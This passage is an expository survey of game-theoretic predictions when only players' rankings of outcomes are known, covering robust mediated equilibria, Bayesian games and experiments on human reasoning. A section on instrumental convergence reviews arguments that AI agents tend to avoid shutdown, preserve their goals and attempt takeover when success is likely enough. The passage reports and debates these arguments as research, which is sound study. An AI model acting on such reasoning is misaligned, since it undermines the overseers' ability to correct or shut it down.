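Σ p(a) · u(a) ≥ Σ q₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) · u(a′, a₋ᵢ).

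The left side is her expected utility from the on-path play, summed over all combinations a. The right side is her expected utility from playing a′ against the punishment, summed over everything the others might do.

Players don't need a mediator if they repeat the game indefinitely and care about their long-run average utility. They rotate through combinations of strategies in the proportions given by p, and punish anyone who departs from the rotation. Results called folk theorems show that such threats can sustain many sorts of behaviour. With three or more players, the punishers may have to coordinate their choices without the punished player's knowledge.

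Every pure Nash equilibrium can serve as the on-path play of a robust equilibrium, because the mediator can have the other players keep playing it when someone deviates. Punishment can also sustain better outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the mediator cooperates for both players when they hand over control and defects against anyone who keeps it, a player who keeps control gets mutual defection at best, so both hand it over. In Conitzer's two 3×3 games with slightly different utilities, the mediator can likewise support (Top, Center) in both games by using Right and Bottom as punishments, so the players need not agree on which game they are in.

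### A finite test for all utility functions

The definition requires an inequality for each of infinitely many utility functions, but Conitzer proves that finitely many comparisons are enough. A plan is robust exactly when, for each player, the on-path play stochastically dominates the lottery from every deviation.

As with the student's courses, a lottery that stochastically dominates another is at least as good under every consistent utility function. But if some deviation makes an outcome of rank r or better more likely than on-path play does, a player would deviate when their utilities are close to 1 for those outcomes and close to 0 for all others.

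So we only need to test utility functions with the values 0 and 1, one for each rank above the worst.

We can therefore find a robust equilibrium with a linear programme. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a) and q₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ), which must be non-negative and add up to 1 within each distribution. For every player i, every rank r above the worst and every strategy a′ of player i, the programme requires that

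Σ p(a) ≥ Σ q₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

The left sum covers the combinations a that player i ranks at r or better. The right sum covers the other players' choices a₋ᵢ for which player i ranks (a′, a₋ᵢ) at r or better. A designer can add a goal, such as making one combination as likely as possible. For the matching-pennies game above, the programme has eight unknown probabilities and twelve of these inequalities.

### Two games of matching pennies

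In ordinary matching pennies, each outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other. Against any punishment, a player can win at least half the time by choosing the better reply. The on-path play must therefore give each player at least a 50% chance of winning, which means exactly 50% for each. The mediator can achieve this by choosing each player's strategy at random, both on the path and in punishments. A plan that always plays the same combination fails because one player would always lose.

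The version with four ranks has no robust equilibrium at all. We can show this by ruling out each of its four combinations in turn:

1. (U,L) is Column's worst outcome, and he can always avoid it by playing R. The on-path play must therefore avoid it too. Similarly, it must avoid (D,L), Row's worst outcome, because she can play U.
2. These are also Row's and Column's best outcomes, so neither player ever gets a best outcome on the path. The punishments must not offer any chance of one either. Row's punishment therefore has to be R for certain, since she could otherwise play U and sometimes get (U,L). Column's has to be U for certain, since he could otherwise play L and sometimes get (D,L).
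3. Against R, Row can play D and be sure of rank 3, so the on-path play can't include (U,R), which she ranks 2. Against U, Column can play R and be sure of rank 3, so it can't include (D,R), which he ranks 2.

No plan the mediator could play is an equilibrium for every pair of consistent utility functions. If we knew the players' utilities, we could calculate a mixed Nash equilibrium and have the mediator play that.

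### A richer Prisoner's Dilemma

In Conitzer's next game, each player has two ways to cooperate and two ways to defect. Rank 8 is best, and Row's rank is again listed first.

| | C1 | C2 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | 7, 4 | 4, 7 | 1, 8 | 1, 8 |
| **C2** | 4, 7 | 7, 4 | 1, 8 | 1, 8 |
| **D1** | 8, 1 | 8, 1 | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **D2** | 8, 1 | 8, 1 | 2, 6 | 5, 3 |

If both players give the mediator control, it can make them cooperate, choosing with equal probability between an outcome with ranks (7, 4) and one with ranks (4, 7). If one player keeps control, the mediator punishes that player by choosing the other's strategy at random from D1 and D2. Row would then get an even chance of ranks 6 and 3 by playing D1, an even chance of 5 and 2 by playing D2, and rank 1 by cooperating. The even chance of 7 and 4 that she gets by giving up control stochastically dominates all of these,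 and the same is true for Column.

Conitzer proves that every robust equilibrium of this game must randomise both on the path and in punishments, and that the two randomisations must differ. The ranks determine the solution completely. Each outcome is in the top half (5 or better) of exactly one player's ranking. By choosing the better of D1 and D2, a punished player can get a top-half outcome at least half the time, and more often if the punishment ever includes cooperation or favours one of D1 and D2 over the other. Each player's chance of a top-half outcome on the path must therefore be at least 1/2. Since the two players' chances add up to 1, each must be exactly 1/2, and both punishments must be even mixtures of D1 and D2.

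Against that punishment, each player has one deviation that never gives less than rank 3, and one that gives rank 6 half the time. The on-path play must therefore never give either player less than rank 3, and must give each rank 6 or better at least half the time. The first condition excludes every outcome with a rank of 1 or 2. Of the remaining outcomes, only (7, 4) gives Row rank 6 or better and only (4, 7) does so for Column, so each must have probability 1/2.

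### How hard it is to find a robust equilibrium

If we know each player's full ranking, the linear programme grows in proportion to the size of the game and the number of outcomes, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. If we don't know how some outcomes compare, there may be exponentially many tests, because there are 2ᵐ ways to assign utilities of 0 and 1 to m outcomes that we can't compare at all.

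Those tests are still sufficient. Suppose a deviation is beneficial under a utility function that has some values between 0 and 1. If we move all the outcomes that share one of these values up or down together, the gain from deviating changes at a constant rate, so in at least one direction it doesn't fall. We can continue in that direction until the value reaches 0, 1 or another outcome's value, and repeat this until only 0 and 1 remain. Conitzer shows that, for any proposed plan, a standard network-flow algorithm can quickly find a test that the plan fails, if there is one. The whole problem can therefore still be solved in polynomial time.

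If we also know some of Row's past choices between lotteries, it is no longer enough to check utility functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Suppose the on-path play gives Row outcome a, and a deviation gives her an even chance of b and c. We know that she likes a at least as much as b, and at least as much as a lottery with a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of c. With only the values 0 and 1, Row never gains by deviating, because if a has utility 0, b and c must too, and if a has utility 1, nothing is better. But a could also have utility 0.45, b 0 and c 1. These values fit what we know, and the deviation then gives her an expected utility of 0.5, which is more than 0.45. A second linear programme can find such cases, so this problem is also solvable in polynomial time.

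The task becomes much harder if we know only that one of several comparisons holds, for example that a player prefers either a to b or a to c. Conitzer shows that finding a robust equilibrium is then coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula can't be true. He converts any formula into a game in which a player can choose between outcomes o₀ and o₁. Given what we know about her preferences, she could prefer o₁ only if the formula can be true. The game has a robust equilibrium exactly when the formula can't be true.

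### Designing play and predicting it

A robust equilibrium predicts players' behaviour only if they have adopted it as their plan. In the richer Prisoner's Dilemma without a mediator or repetition, D1 is better than either way of cooperating, whatever the other player does. Repeated deletion therefore leaves only the four combinations in which both players defect, and the robust equilibrium uses none of them. Even if we know there is a mediator, there may be several robust equilibria. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the mediator could also have both players always defect.

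The test is exact for a mediator, but it can be too strict for repeated games, where punishers may do better by adapting to what the player does. Planning a fixed sequence of different punishments doesn't help, because using their average in every round works at least as well. Conitzer gives the example of a player who prefers one of three colours, but her opponent doesn't know which. Each round, she gets 1 if she plays her colour and he plays a different one, and 0 otherwise. If he plays a fixed mixture, he chooses some colour with probability at most 1/3, so a player who prefers that colour can average at least 2/3 per round. If he copies her previous choice, she can't score in two rounds in a row, so she averages at most 1/2. Copying works only if he can see her choices and her preferences stay the same.

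Conitzer argues that robustness is especially important when cooperation relies on threats. If the players misjudge each other's utilities, a punishment may be too weak to deter a deviation, and they may have to carry out a damaging threat that nobody expected to use. He expects such threats to be particularly common among AI agents. In a program game, for instance, each player submits a program that can read the others' programs before it acts, so it can respond to a planned deviation at once.

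This is a good reason to prefer plans that need only rankings, but the agents must still be able to verify each other's programs or hand control to a mediator they trust. Conitzer leaves open whether program games can sustain exactly the same outcomes as a mediator, as other researchers have conjectured. A plan robust to errors about strength of preference can still fail if the agents get the rankings wrong.

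### Predicting sets of strategies

Another approach is to predict a set of strategies for each player, without giving probabilities. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley proposed the saddle, a smallest collection of sets, one per player, such that for every strategy outside a player's set, some strategy inside it does better whatever the other players choose from their sets. We can find a saddle knowing only how each player ranks the outcomes.

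In the running example, T is better than M and B against L, and L is better than R against T, so (T,L) on its own is a saddle. In the matching-pennies game with four ranks, the only saddle contains every strategy. A saddle therefore exists even where there is no pure equilibrium, though it may not exclude any strategies.

In *Choice-theoretic Solutions for Strategic Form Games*, Duggan and Le Breton (2014) apply the same idea to Börgers dominance. In a Börgers solution, each player's set contains exactly the strategies that are not Börgers-dominated when the other players stay within their sets. The largest solution is always unique and consists of the strategies that survive repeated Börgers deletion. In the running example, the largest solution contains all six combinations, while the smallest contains only (T,L).

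The smallest solution is a reasonable prediction if the players already expect each other to stay within it, but common belief in rationality doesn't imply that they do. A game may also have several smallest solutions. If two people want to meet and can choose between two places, meeting at either place is a smallest solution. Duggan and Le Breton prove that the smallest solution is unique in two-player zero-sum games and in games with only one Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed.

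Ordinary weak dominance can instead leave no solution. Suppose U is better for Row than D against L and equally good against R, while Column prefers R against U and L against D. If Column might play either strategy, Row drops D, and Column then drops L. But U and D tie against R, so D becomes acceptable again, and then so does L. Börgers dominance avoids this cycle because it doesn't exclude D.

### Averaging over possible utilities

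Pieroth and Bichler's method gives a probability for each combination of strategies, but the analyst must first say how likely each utility function is. It applies an existing method, α-Rank, to each possible set of utilities and averages the results.

α-Rank models each player as a population whose members all use the same strategy. Occasionally a mutant with a different strategy appears, and the more that strategy would gain, the more likely it is to take over the population. α sets how strongly this process favours better strategies. In the long run, play moves among the combinations, and α-Rank measures the share of time it spends at each. The players don't need to agree on an equilibrium, but the prediction depends on this model of how they learn.

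In one example of the method, two players compete for a prize, and each can act as a Hawk or a Dove. A Hawk takes the prize from a Dove, two Doves each have an even chance of getting it, and two Hawks fight, which gives each an even chance of the prize or an injury. Both players rank the prize first, nothing second and injury last. Against a Hawk, playing Dove gives a player nothing for certain, while playing Hawk gives an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. As with Row's safe option B, the choice depends on whether the utility of getting nothing is above or below 1/2.

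Suppose each player's utility for getting nothing is independently 1/3 with probability p and 2/3 otherwise. Both players act as Hawks if both have the lower value, which happens with probability p². In all other cases one player backs down, so each of the two combinations of a Hawk and a Dove has probability (1 − p²)/2. Even if p is 0.98, one player backs down almost 4% of the time.

The larger example concerns the Boston mechanism, a procedure for assigning students to schools. Five students compete for two places at a Gold school, one at Silver and one at Bronze, and all rank the schools in that order. The schools prefer three of the students (the "strong" students) to the other two. Each student submits a list of schools, and in each round the schools permanently admit students from those who apply.

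In equilibrium, if the strong students like Gold enough, they list it first and Bronze second, and the others list Silver first. A strong student then has a 2/3 chance of Gold and a 1/3 chance of Bronze, but she could get Silver for certain by listing it first. If Gold has utility 100 and Bronze 25, her gamble has an expected utility of 75, so these equilibria hold only if Silver's utility is at most 75. With Silver at 70, α-Rank assigns them about 97% of the probability.

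Pieroth and Bichler then let each student's utilities vary around these values, with standard deviations of 6 for Gold, 3 for Silver and 2 for Bronze. The probability of the same equilibria falls to about 60%, mostly because the strong students may not all prefer the gamble to Silver. Under these distributions, each strong student prefers it with a probability of about 84%, so all three do about 59% of the time. If the standard deviations were half as large, all three would prefer it about 93% of the time, so the prediction depends heavily on how much uncertainty the analyst assumes.

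## Probability distributions over the possible utility functions

Pieroth and Bichler's method uses the analyst's own probabilities for the players' utilities. The players may also believe some utility functions are more likely than others, and these beliefs affect how they play. An analyst who knows these beliefs can often predict much more, but one who is wrong about them may rule out what the players actually do.

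### Bayesian games

To describe a player's beliefs fully, we would have to list what she thinks about the others' utility functions, what she thinks they think about hers, and so on without end. In 1967–68, John Harsanyi avoided this by giving each player a type, which determines her utility function and the probabilities she assigns to the other players' types. Each of those types determines probabilities in the same way, so we can work out the whole list from her type.

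We call a game with such types a Bayesian game. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player, whatever her type, chooses a best reply given her probabilities for the other players' types and what players of those types do. Economists often assume a common prior, a single probability distribution over all combinations of types. Each player starts from it and updates it when she learns her own type, so players can disagree only if they have learned different things.

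In the running example, suppose Row knows x, the utility of her safe option B. The common prior gives x = 1/3 a probability of 60% and x = 2/3 a probability of 40%. This is the case we considered earlier, with a 40% chance that x is at least 1/2, so in the only Bayesian equilibrium Column plays L and Row plays T whether x is 1/3 or 2/3.

If we swap the two probabilities, this equilibrium remains and two more appear. In one of them, Column plays L with probability 2/3. T then earns Row 2/3, so she plays T if x is 1/3 and is indifferent between T and B if x is 2/3. If she plays B five-sixths of the time when she is indifferent, the overall probability of B is 60% × 5/6 = 1/2, which makes Column indifferent between L and R. In the other, Column plays L with probability 1/3 and Row uses M in place of T. Each of the game's six combinations of actions can occur in at least one of the three equilibria.

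### A bound on one probability

We can predict (T,L) without the exact probabilities, as long as everyone knows that Column thinks x is more likely than not to be below 1/2. He then gives B a probability below 50% too, so L is better for him than R. Even a Row with x = 0.9 replies to L with T, because T gives her 1 for certain.

The prediction depends on what Column believes and on whether Row knows it. In the table, the analyst doesn't know x.

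| Column's probability that x is at least 1/2 | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2, and everyone knows this | 1 |
| Below 1/2, but Row doesn't know this | 3 |
| 1/2 or more, and everyone knows this | 6 |
| Could be anything | 6 |

If we remove the bound, Column may again think that Row will probably play B, and so he may play R. If Row expects R, she plays M, and if she is unsure, she may play B when x is at least 1/2. All six combinations are possible again. If Column's probability is below 1/2 but Row doesn't know this, Column still plays L, but Row may choose any of her three strategies.

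The bound is very informative, but a small change in Column's probability can change the prediction abruptly. We predict one combination if everyone knows that this probability is 49%, but we can't exclude any if everyone knows it is 51%. The analyst's own belief that x is probably below 1/2 limits how likely they should think B is, but it isn't enough to predict one combination, because Column may disagree and play R.

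Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, give a general method for using such partial information about beliefs. Like belief-free rationalizability, the method deletes pairs of a strategy and a utility function, but it allows only beliefs that meet stated restrictions, such as the bound above. Interim correlated rationalizability instead requires the players' complete beliefs about each other's utilities. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that, in simultaneous-move games, the surviving pairs are exactly those that occur in some Bayesian equilibrium consistent with the restrictions, with or without a common prior. An analyst who trusts the bound but no particular prior can therefore use the bound without choosing a prior.

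Battigalli and Siniscalchi also warn that simple Bayesian models can contain assumptions the analyst doesn't intend. If a player has no private information, most models give him a single type, so everyone automatically knows his beliefs. In the running example, this hidden assumption reduces the prediction from three combinations to one.

Some restrictions on the probability distribution involve hardly any numbers. In one version of King Solomon's dilemma, a planner wants to give an object to whichever of two people values it more, without charging that person anything. Both people know who that is, but the planner doesn't. The planner invites them to an auction, and if only one accepts, that person gets the object for free. If both accept, each pays a small entry fee and then bids. After five rounds of deletion, the only prediction is that the person who values the object less stays away.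 This requires a player who is unsure how much the other values the object to give each possible value a positive probability, but the size of that probability doesn't matter.

Restrictions can also contradict each other. If Column thinks there is a 40% chance that x is at least 1/2, he can't both believe that Row is rational and expect her to play B 60% of the time. If an analyst assumes all of this, no strategy survives. In finite games, restrictions that concern only the players' utilities never eliminate every strategy.

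### Where a prior could come from

The distribution could come from experience. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe large populations whose members meet at random to play a game, with public statistics on how often each combination of utilities and outcomes occurs. Players could base their beliefs on these statistics. Records of behaviour alone may not be enough, because if every Row plays T and every Column plays L, the records will be the same however x is distributed. Someone would then have to measure x separately, for example by offering people choices between lotteries.

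Without data, an analyst might try to treat all utility functions alike. If every value of x between 0 and 1 is equally likely, x is at least 1/2 with probability exactly 1/2, which is just too high for us to exclude anything. But there are other ways to treat outcomes alike. We could draw three utilities independently from the same distribution, put them in order, and rescale them so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The result depends on the distribution:

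- With a uniform distribution, the chance that x is at least 1/2 is again 1/2.
- With an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high values rare, it is 1/3. If the players share this prior, (T,L) is the only prediction.
- With the mirror image of that distribution, in which high values are common, it is 2/3, and all six combinations are possible.

None of these procedures favours any outcome over another, so impartiality between outcomes doesn't tell us which one to use.

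A common prior also restricts players' beliefs about things other than utilities. In ordinary matching pennies, both players can be certain of winning without either being irrational. With a common prior, their initial chances of winning must add up to 1, and since each can secure 1/2, both are 1/2. When players know each other's utilities, the Bayesian equilibria with a common prior are what Robert Aumann called correlated equilibria. Battigalli and Siniscalchi note that some games have rationalizable strategies that are never played in any correlated equilibrium. An analyst who assumes a common prior therefore needs a reason to think the players' beliefs have a common origin.

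### Counting utility functions for one agent

We may want to know what a single agent would do under most of the utility functions it might have. Researchers often ask this about AI systems whose goals are unknown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence.

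*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for agents that follow optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, each with a reward.

Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to final state a, or right, where it can choose between final states b and c. It stays in the final state forever and its utility is its average reward, so only the final state matters. The three final states have rewards 1, x and 0 in some order, with x between 0 and 1, so there are six possible assignments.

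| a | b | c | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | Left |
| 1 | 0 | x | Left |
| x | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | x | Right |
| x | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 0 | x | 1 | Right |

Right is best in four of the six cases, whatever x is. Swapping the rewards of a and b turns each of the two cases where left is best into one where right is best. Right is also best in the other two cases, where c has the highest reward.

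Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting permutations. They take any reward function and consider every way of permuting its values among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every starting reward function, at least as many permutations favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative over it. This definition doesn't need a probability distribution over reward functions, though it gives every permutation the same weight.

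Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent could settle into. Suppose that swapping some states turns D′ into a subset of D, and that any other pattern that could be uniquely best shares no states with either set. Then, for most reward functions, settling into D is optimal at least as often as settling into D′. In the example, D contains staying at b and staying at c, and D′ contains only staying at a. A similar result holds for agents that discount future rewards, but under stricter conditions on the environment.

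Most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to avoid shutdown if it can be in only one state after shutdown but could settle into many others while running. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible states. Most reward functions over these states therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

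Keeping options open is not always optimal. The paper measures power roughly by the average reward an agent could achieve across many reward functions. In one example, going north gives access to three final states, while going northeast gives quicker access to two of them. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so north offers more power. But north is optimal only when the third state is the best, which happens a third of the time. In the other cases, going northeast reaches the best state sooner.

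Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, because real systems rarely behave optimally and often see only part of their environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and covers any decision procedure that we can redirect from one outcome to another by changing its parameters. For example, suppose an agent in the tree above reaches the best final state 70% of the time, the second-best 20% and the worst 10%. It is still more likely to go right than left in four of the six cases.

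### What random desires favour

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we drew its desires at random. He independently draws a number for each way the world might turn out, using distributions that are symmetric about the same mean.

In a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one of them is to acquire resources. With three or more options, the agent can be more likely to choose some than others, though each of n options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance. Gallow finds three biases in such agents' choices.

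If each outcome's utility is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose it can choose between two sure outcomes and a lottery with an even chance of two other outcomes. It has about a 35% chance of choosing each sure outcome and about a 30% chance of choosing the lottery. The lottery's expected utility is the average of two random numbers, so it is less likely to be high, and an option needs a high utility to beat several others.

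The agent is also more likely to choose options that allow more choices later, as in the tree above. Suppose it is offered one of ten prizes today and can either take it or wait for the other nine, which it will see one at a time. If the waiting itself doesn't matter to the agent, it waits unless today's prize is the best of the ten, so it waits with probability 9/10.

In many simple decisions, an agent with randomly drawn utilities is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose that changing them would lead the agent to choose a, while keeping them would let it choose a or b. The agent may care whether its desires have changed as well as what it gets, so it compares one random number with the larger of two others. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve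 its goals. Gallow claims only that agents tend to keep their desires, and he also describes an agent whose best way to achieve its goal is to change that goal.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false". For instance, a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and if it survives, it faces the same decision again. Playing may lead to many more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also stresses that an option can be more likely than the alternatives without being likely. He thinks the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

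### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He makes fewer assumptions about how the utility function is drawn. He assumes that permuting a function's utilities among outcomes doesn't change its probability, that every region of utility functions has positive probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

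He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it. Survival usually offers more lotteries, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by being destroyed. Free information does too, since the agent can always ignore it.

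This argument treats the outcome as the same whether the agent was destroyed or chose to do nothing. Gallow thinks that for real decisions we should let the agent care how an outcome came about. The two positions then have no outcomes in common, so neither range of outcomes can contain the other. Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from how outcomes are defined.

Tarsney also considers positions whose ranges match only after we permute the outcomes, as left and right do in the tree. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the position with the larger range, but not necessarily more likely, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen that position without them.

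He then proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. With three outcomes, his proof uses two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. If the outcomes have utilities 1, x and 0, the agent's expected utility is (1 + x)/2 from ruling out the worst outcome and 0.6 + 0.2x from promoting the best. It prefers the first position if x is above 1/3 and the second if x is below 1/3.

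Permuting the utilities doesn't affect this comparison, so counting permutations can't settle it. We would have to know whether the agent is easy to please, with most outcomes nearly as good as the best, or hard to please, with most nearly as bad as the worst.

Tarsney concludes that the idea that agents have reason to seek power has some truth, but may not help us much in predicting what they do. The idea is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any utility function would have reason to seek such power, unless it already expects a very good outcome or would have to give up too much in the attempt. We can infer less in a world with many competing agents, where none has a realistic chance of gaining that much power.

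### Objections and replies

These results depend on how we count utility functions. In the tree, going right is best for more permutations because it leads to two final states, while going left leads only to a. If we described a as ten different states that the agent could choose between after going left, left would be best for ten-twelfths of the permutations. The theorem is correct for either description, but whoever applies it has to decide which differences between states to include. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that, even when the states are fixed, some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

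Training gives a further reason to doubt equal weights. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and a system trained for a task seems more likely to have that task as its goal than an arbitrary one. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that, insofar as trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on, they will seek power for most settings of the reward function.

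Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems have random goals, and he leaves open whether training will reliably remove a tendency to seek power. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be worrying. That seems like a good reason for caution, but we can't determine from his theorems whether the chance for a trained system is anywhere near 50%.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the different objection that an agent may not pursue power even if power would improve its chances of achieving many of its goals, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. To show that AI would disempower humanity, we would also have to show that it cared too little about the consequences to be deterred. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try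 to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

A utility function can penalise seeking power if its outcomes describe how the agent got its power. Tarsney considers agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. He accepts that a tendency to seek power would then not be certain, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. The two are no longer equally likely once we know, for example, that developers have trained the agent to avoid seizing control.

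When we know how an agent ranks the outcomes, counting over all permutations helps little. If the agent in the tree ranks a first, it goes left, even though right is best in four of the six cases. We still don't know x, and we can't learn anything about it by permuting the outcomes.

We can predict some attempts to gain power from an agent's ranking of outcomes alone. Suppose an agent that does nothing has equal chances of its best, middle and worst outcomes. It could instead attempt to take full control, which gives it the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. If the best outcome has utility 1, the middle x and the worst 0, doing nothing has an expected utility of (1 + x)/3, which is between 1/3 and 2/3. So the agent makes the attempt if its chance of success is at least 2/3, and doesn't if the chance is at most 1/3, whatever x is. If the chance is between these limits,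 we need to know x or how likely its possible values are.

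## Tests of the assumptions on people and on AI systems

Most of the predictions so far assume that each player has a stable ranking of the outcomes, maximises expected utility, and believes that the other players are rational and reason about one another in the same way. Experimenters have tested these assumptions on people and, more recently, on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

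Some failures do more damage than others.

| Assumption that fails | What happens to the predictions |
|---|---|
| Stable ranking | We can't rely on any of them. |
| Expected-utility maximisation | We can't infer utilities from past choices between lotteries, but players may still avoid a strategy that another pure strategy strictly dominates. |
| Belief in others' rationality | The first round of deletion still works, but later rounds don't. |

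### How far people reason about one another

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, measured how many layers of belief in rationality people use. Her subjects played ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the next player's. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan form such a ring. Dan has one choice that is best whatever the others do, so he only has to be rational to make it. Carol's best choice depends on Dan's, so she also has to believe that he is rational. Bob's depends on Carol's, so he has to believe that she is rational and that she believes Dan is. Ann's depends on Bob's, so she needs one more layer of belief than he does.

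A subject might make the predicted choice by luck, so Kneeland compared games that differ only in Dan's payoffs, with a different choice being best for him in each. Carol changes her choice too if she takes his payoffs into account, but has no reason to if she ignores them. Each subject plays in every position, and the positions in which she responds to the change show how many layers she uses.

| Deepest level a subject reaches | Subjects at this level | Subjects at this level or deeper |
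|---|---|---|
| Not rational | 7% | 100% |
| Rational | 22% | 93% |
| Also believes that others are rational | 27% | 71% |
| Also holds second-order beliefs in rationality | 22% | 44% |
| Also holds third-order beliefs or higher | 22% | 22% |

In the running example, when both players know that x is 1/3, Column needs the level of reasoning in the third row of this table to work out that he should play L, and Row needs the level in the fourth to work out that she should play T. If the shares in the table applied to this game, both players in a random pair would reason far enough about 31% of the time (0.71 × 0.44). Other pairs might still play (T,L), but not for the reasons that justify the prediction. Many predictions in random 10×10 games require seven rounds of deletion, which is much more reasoning than most of Kneeland's subjects showed.

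People might stop reasoning early because they can't go any further, or because they doubt that others can. Healy (2024) notes in *Epistemic Experiments* that Amanda Friedenberg and Kneeland have extended the ring design to separate these explanations. Someone who stops only because she doubts her opponents' ability might reason further against people she knows to be experts.

### Tests that don't depend on risk attitudes

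Guarino recommends tests based on rankings for experiments like Kneeland's, because the experimenter then needs no assumption about the subjects' risk attitudes. Suppose an experimenter pays $3 for Row's best outcomes in the running example, $1 for the middle ones and nothing for the worst. If utility equals money, x is 1/3, and mixing T and M equally earns $1.50 on average, so the experimenter might call anyone who plays B irrational. But if a subject is risk-averse and her utility is the square root of her payment, x is about 0.58, and B is her best reply when she thinks L and R are equally likely.

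This can't happen with Dan's choice in the ring. One option pays him more than the others whatever anyone else does, so he should choose it however he feels about risk. If Carol is certain of what Dan will do, she is also choosing between sure payments. But if she thinks he might make a mistake, she faces a lottery, and her attitude to risk matters again.

In games with several moves, the experimenter can ask each subject for a complete plan in advance and check whether it is conditionally Börgers dominated. The experimenter still has to know how the subject ranks the outcomes, which may not be clear from the payments alone.

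### Telling players each other's rankings

Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, asked 164 people to rank eight pairs of payments, each with an amount for themselves and an amount for someone else. Only 55% of the rankings were consistent with caring just about one's own money. The subjects then played four games built from the same pairs of payments, with two strategies per player. One group could see how their opponents ranked the outcomes of the current game, while the other saw only their own rankings.

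The main comparison covers 147 decisions in which the subject had no dominant strategy but the opponent did. For instance, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma might want to cooperate if her opponent does and defect otherwise. If she can see from his ranking of the outcomes that he does best by defecting whatever she does, and she believes he is rational, she should defect. If she can't see his ranking, she has to guess what he will do.

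Subjects made the predicted choice about 29% of the time when they didn't know their opponent's ranking and about 51% of the time when they did. The second round of deletion was therefore more accurate when subjects knew the ranking, but it still failed in almost half the cases. Subjects were more likely to choose a strategy if it avoided their worst outcome or could lead to their best one, like the pessimists and optimists described in an earlier section.

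People may not be good at guessing rankings either. In an earlier experiment by Healy, which Brunner and colleagues describe, both players correctly predicted each other's ranking in only 64% of games.

A more basic prediction, that people don't play strictly dominated strategies, also failed. In the 276 cases where a subject's own ranking made one of her strategies strictly dominated, she played that strategy about a quarter of the time. About a third of the subjects did so at least once. No belief about the opponent and no attitude to risk can justify such a choice, so either the stated ranking didn't apply in the game or the subject failed to follow it. Dominated choices were about as common when the opponent couldn't see the ranking, which suggests that subjects weren't making them because they had misstated their rankings to mislead opponents. When Brunner and colleagues excluded everyone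 who had made a dominated choice, revealing the rankings had a larger effect, raising the share of predicted choices from about 24% to about 56%.

### Measuring utilities and beliefs

Healy measured utilities as well as rankings, using much the same method as Bonanno's. To find a subject's utility for receiving $5 while her opponent receives $10, he asked her what chance of both receiving $20, with both receiving nothing otherwise, would be equally good. He also asked subjects how likely they thought their opponent was to make each choice. He could then check whether each subject played a best reply to her own belief.

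One of his games had these payments, with Row's first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | $10, $5 | $15, $15 |
| **D** | $5, $10 | $1, $1 |

If both players care only about their own money, Row should play U, and Column, expecting this, should play R. All 75 row players chose U. Among the column players, 67 had utilities consistent with self-interest. All 67 thought U likely enough to make R their best reply, yet 14 of them (21%) played L.

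These 14 expected Row to be rational, so the third assumption held. But they did not maximise expected utility, at least if they cared only about the payments. Healy suspects that they wanted to avoid any chance of ending up with $1, a preference that his utility measurements did not capture. When other subjects played the game in turns and Column could see Row's move, 28 out of 30 chose R. Predictions based on backward induction may therefore be more reliable than predictions that require people to act on a belief.

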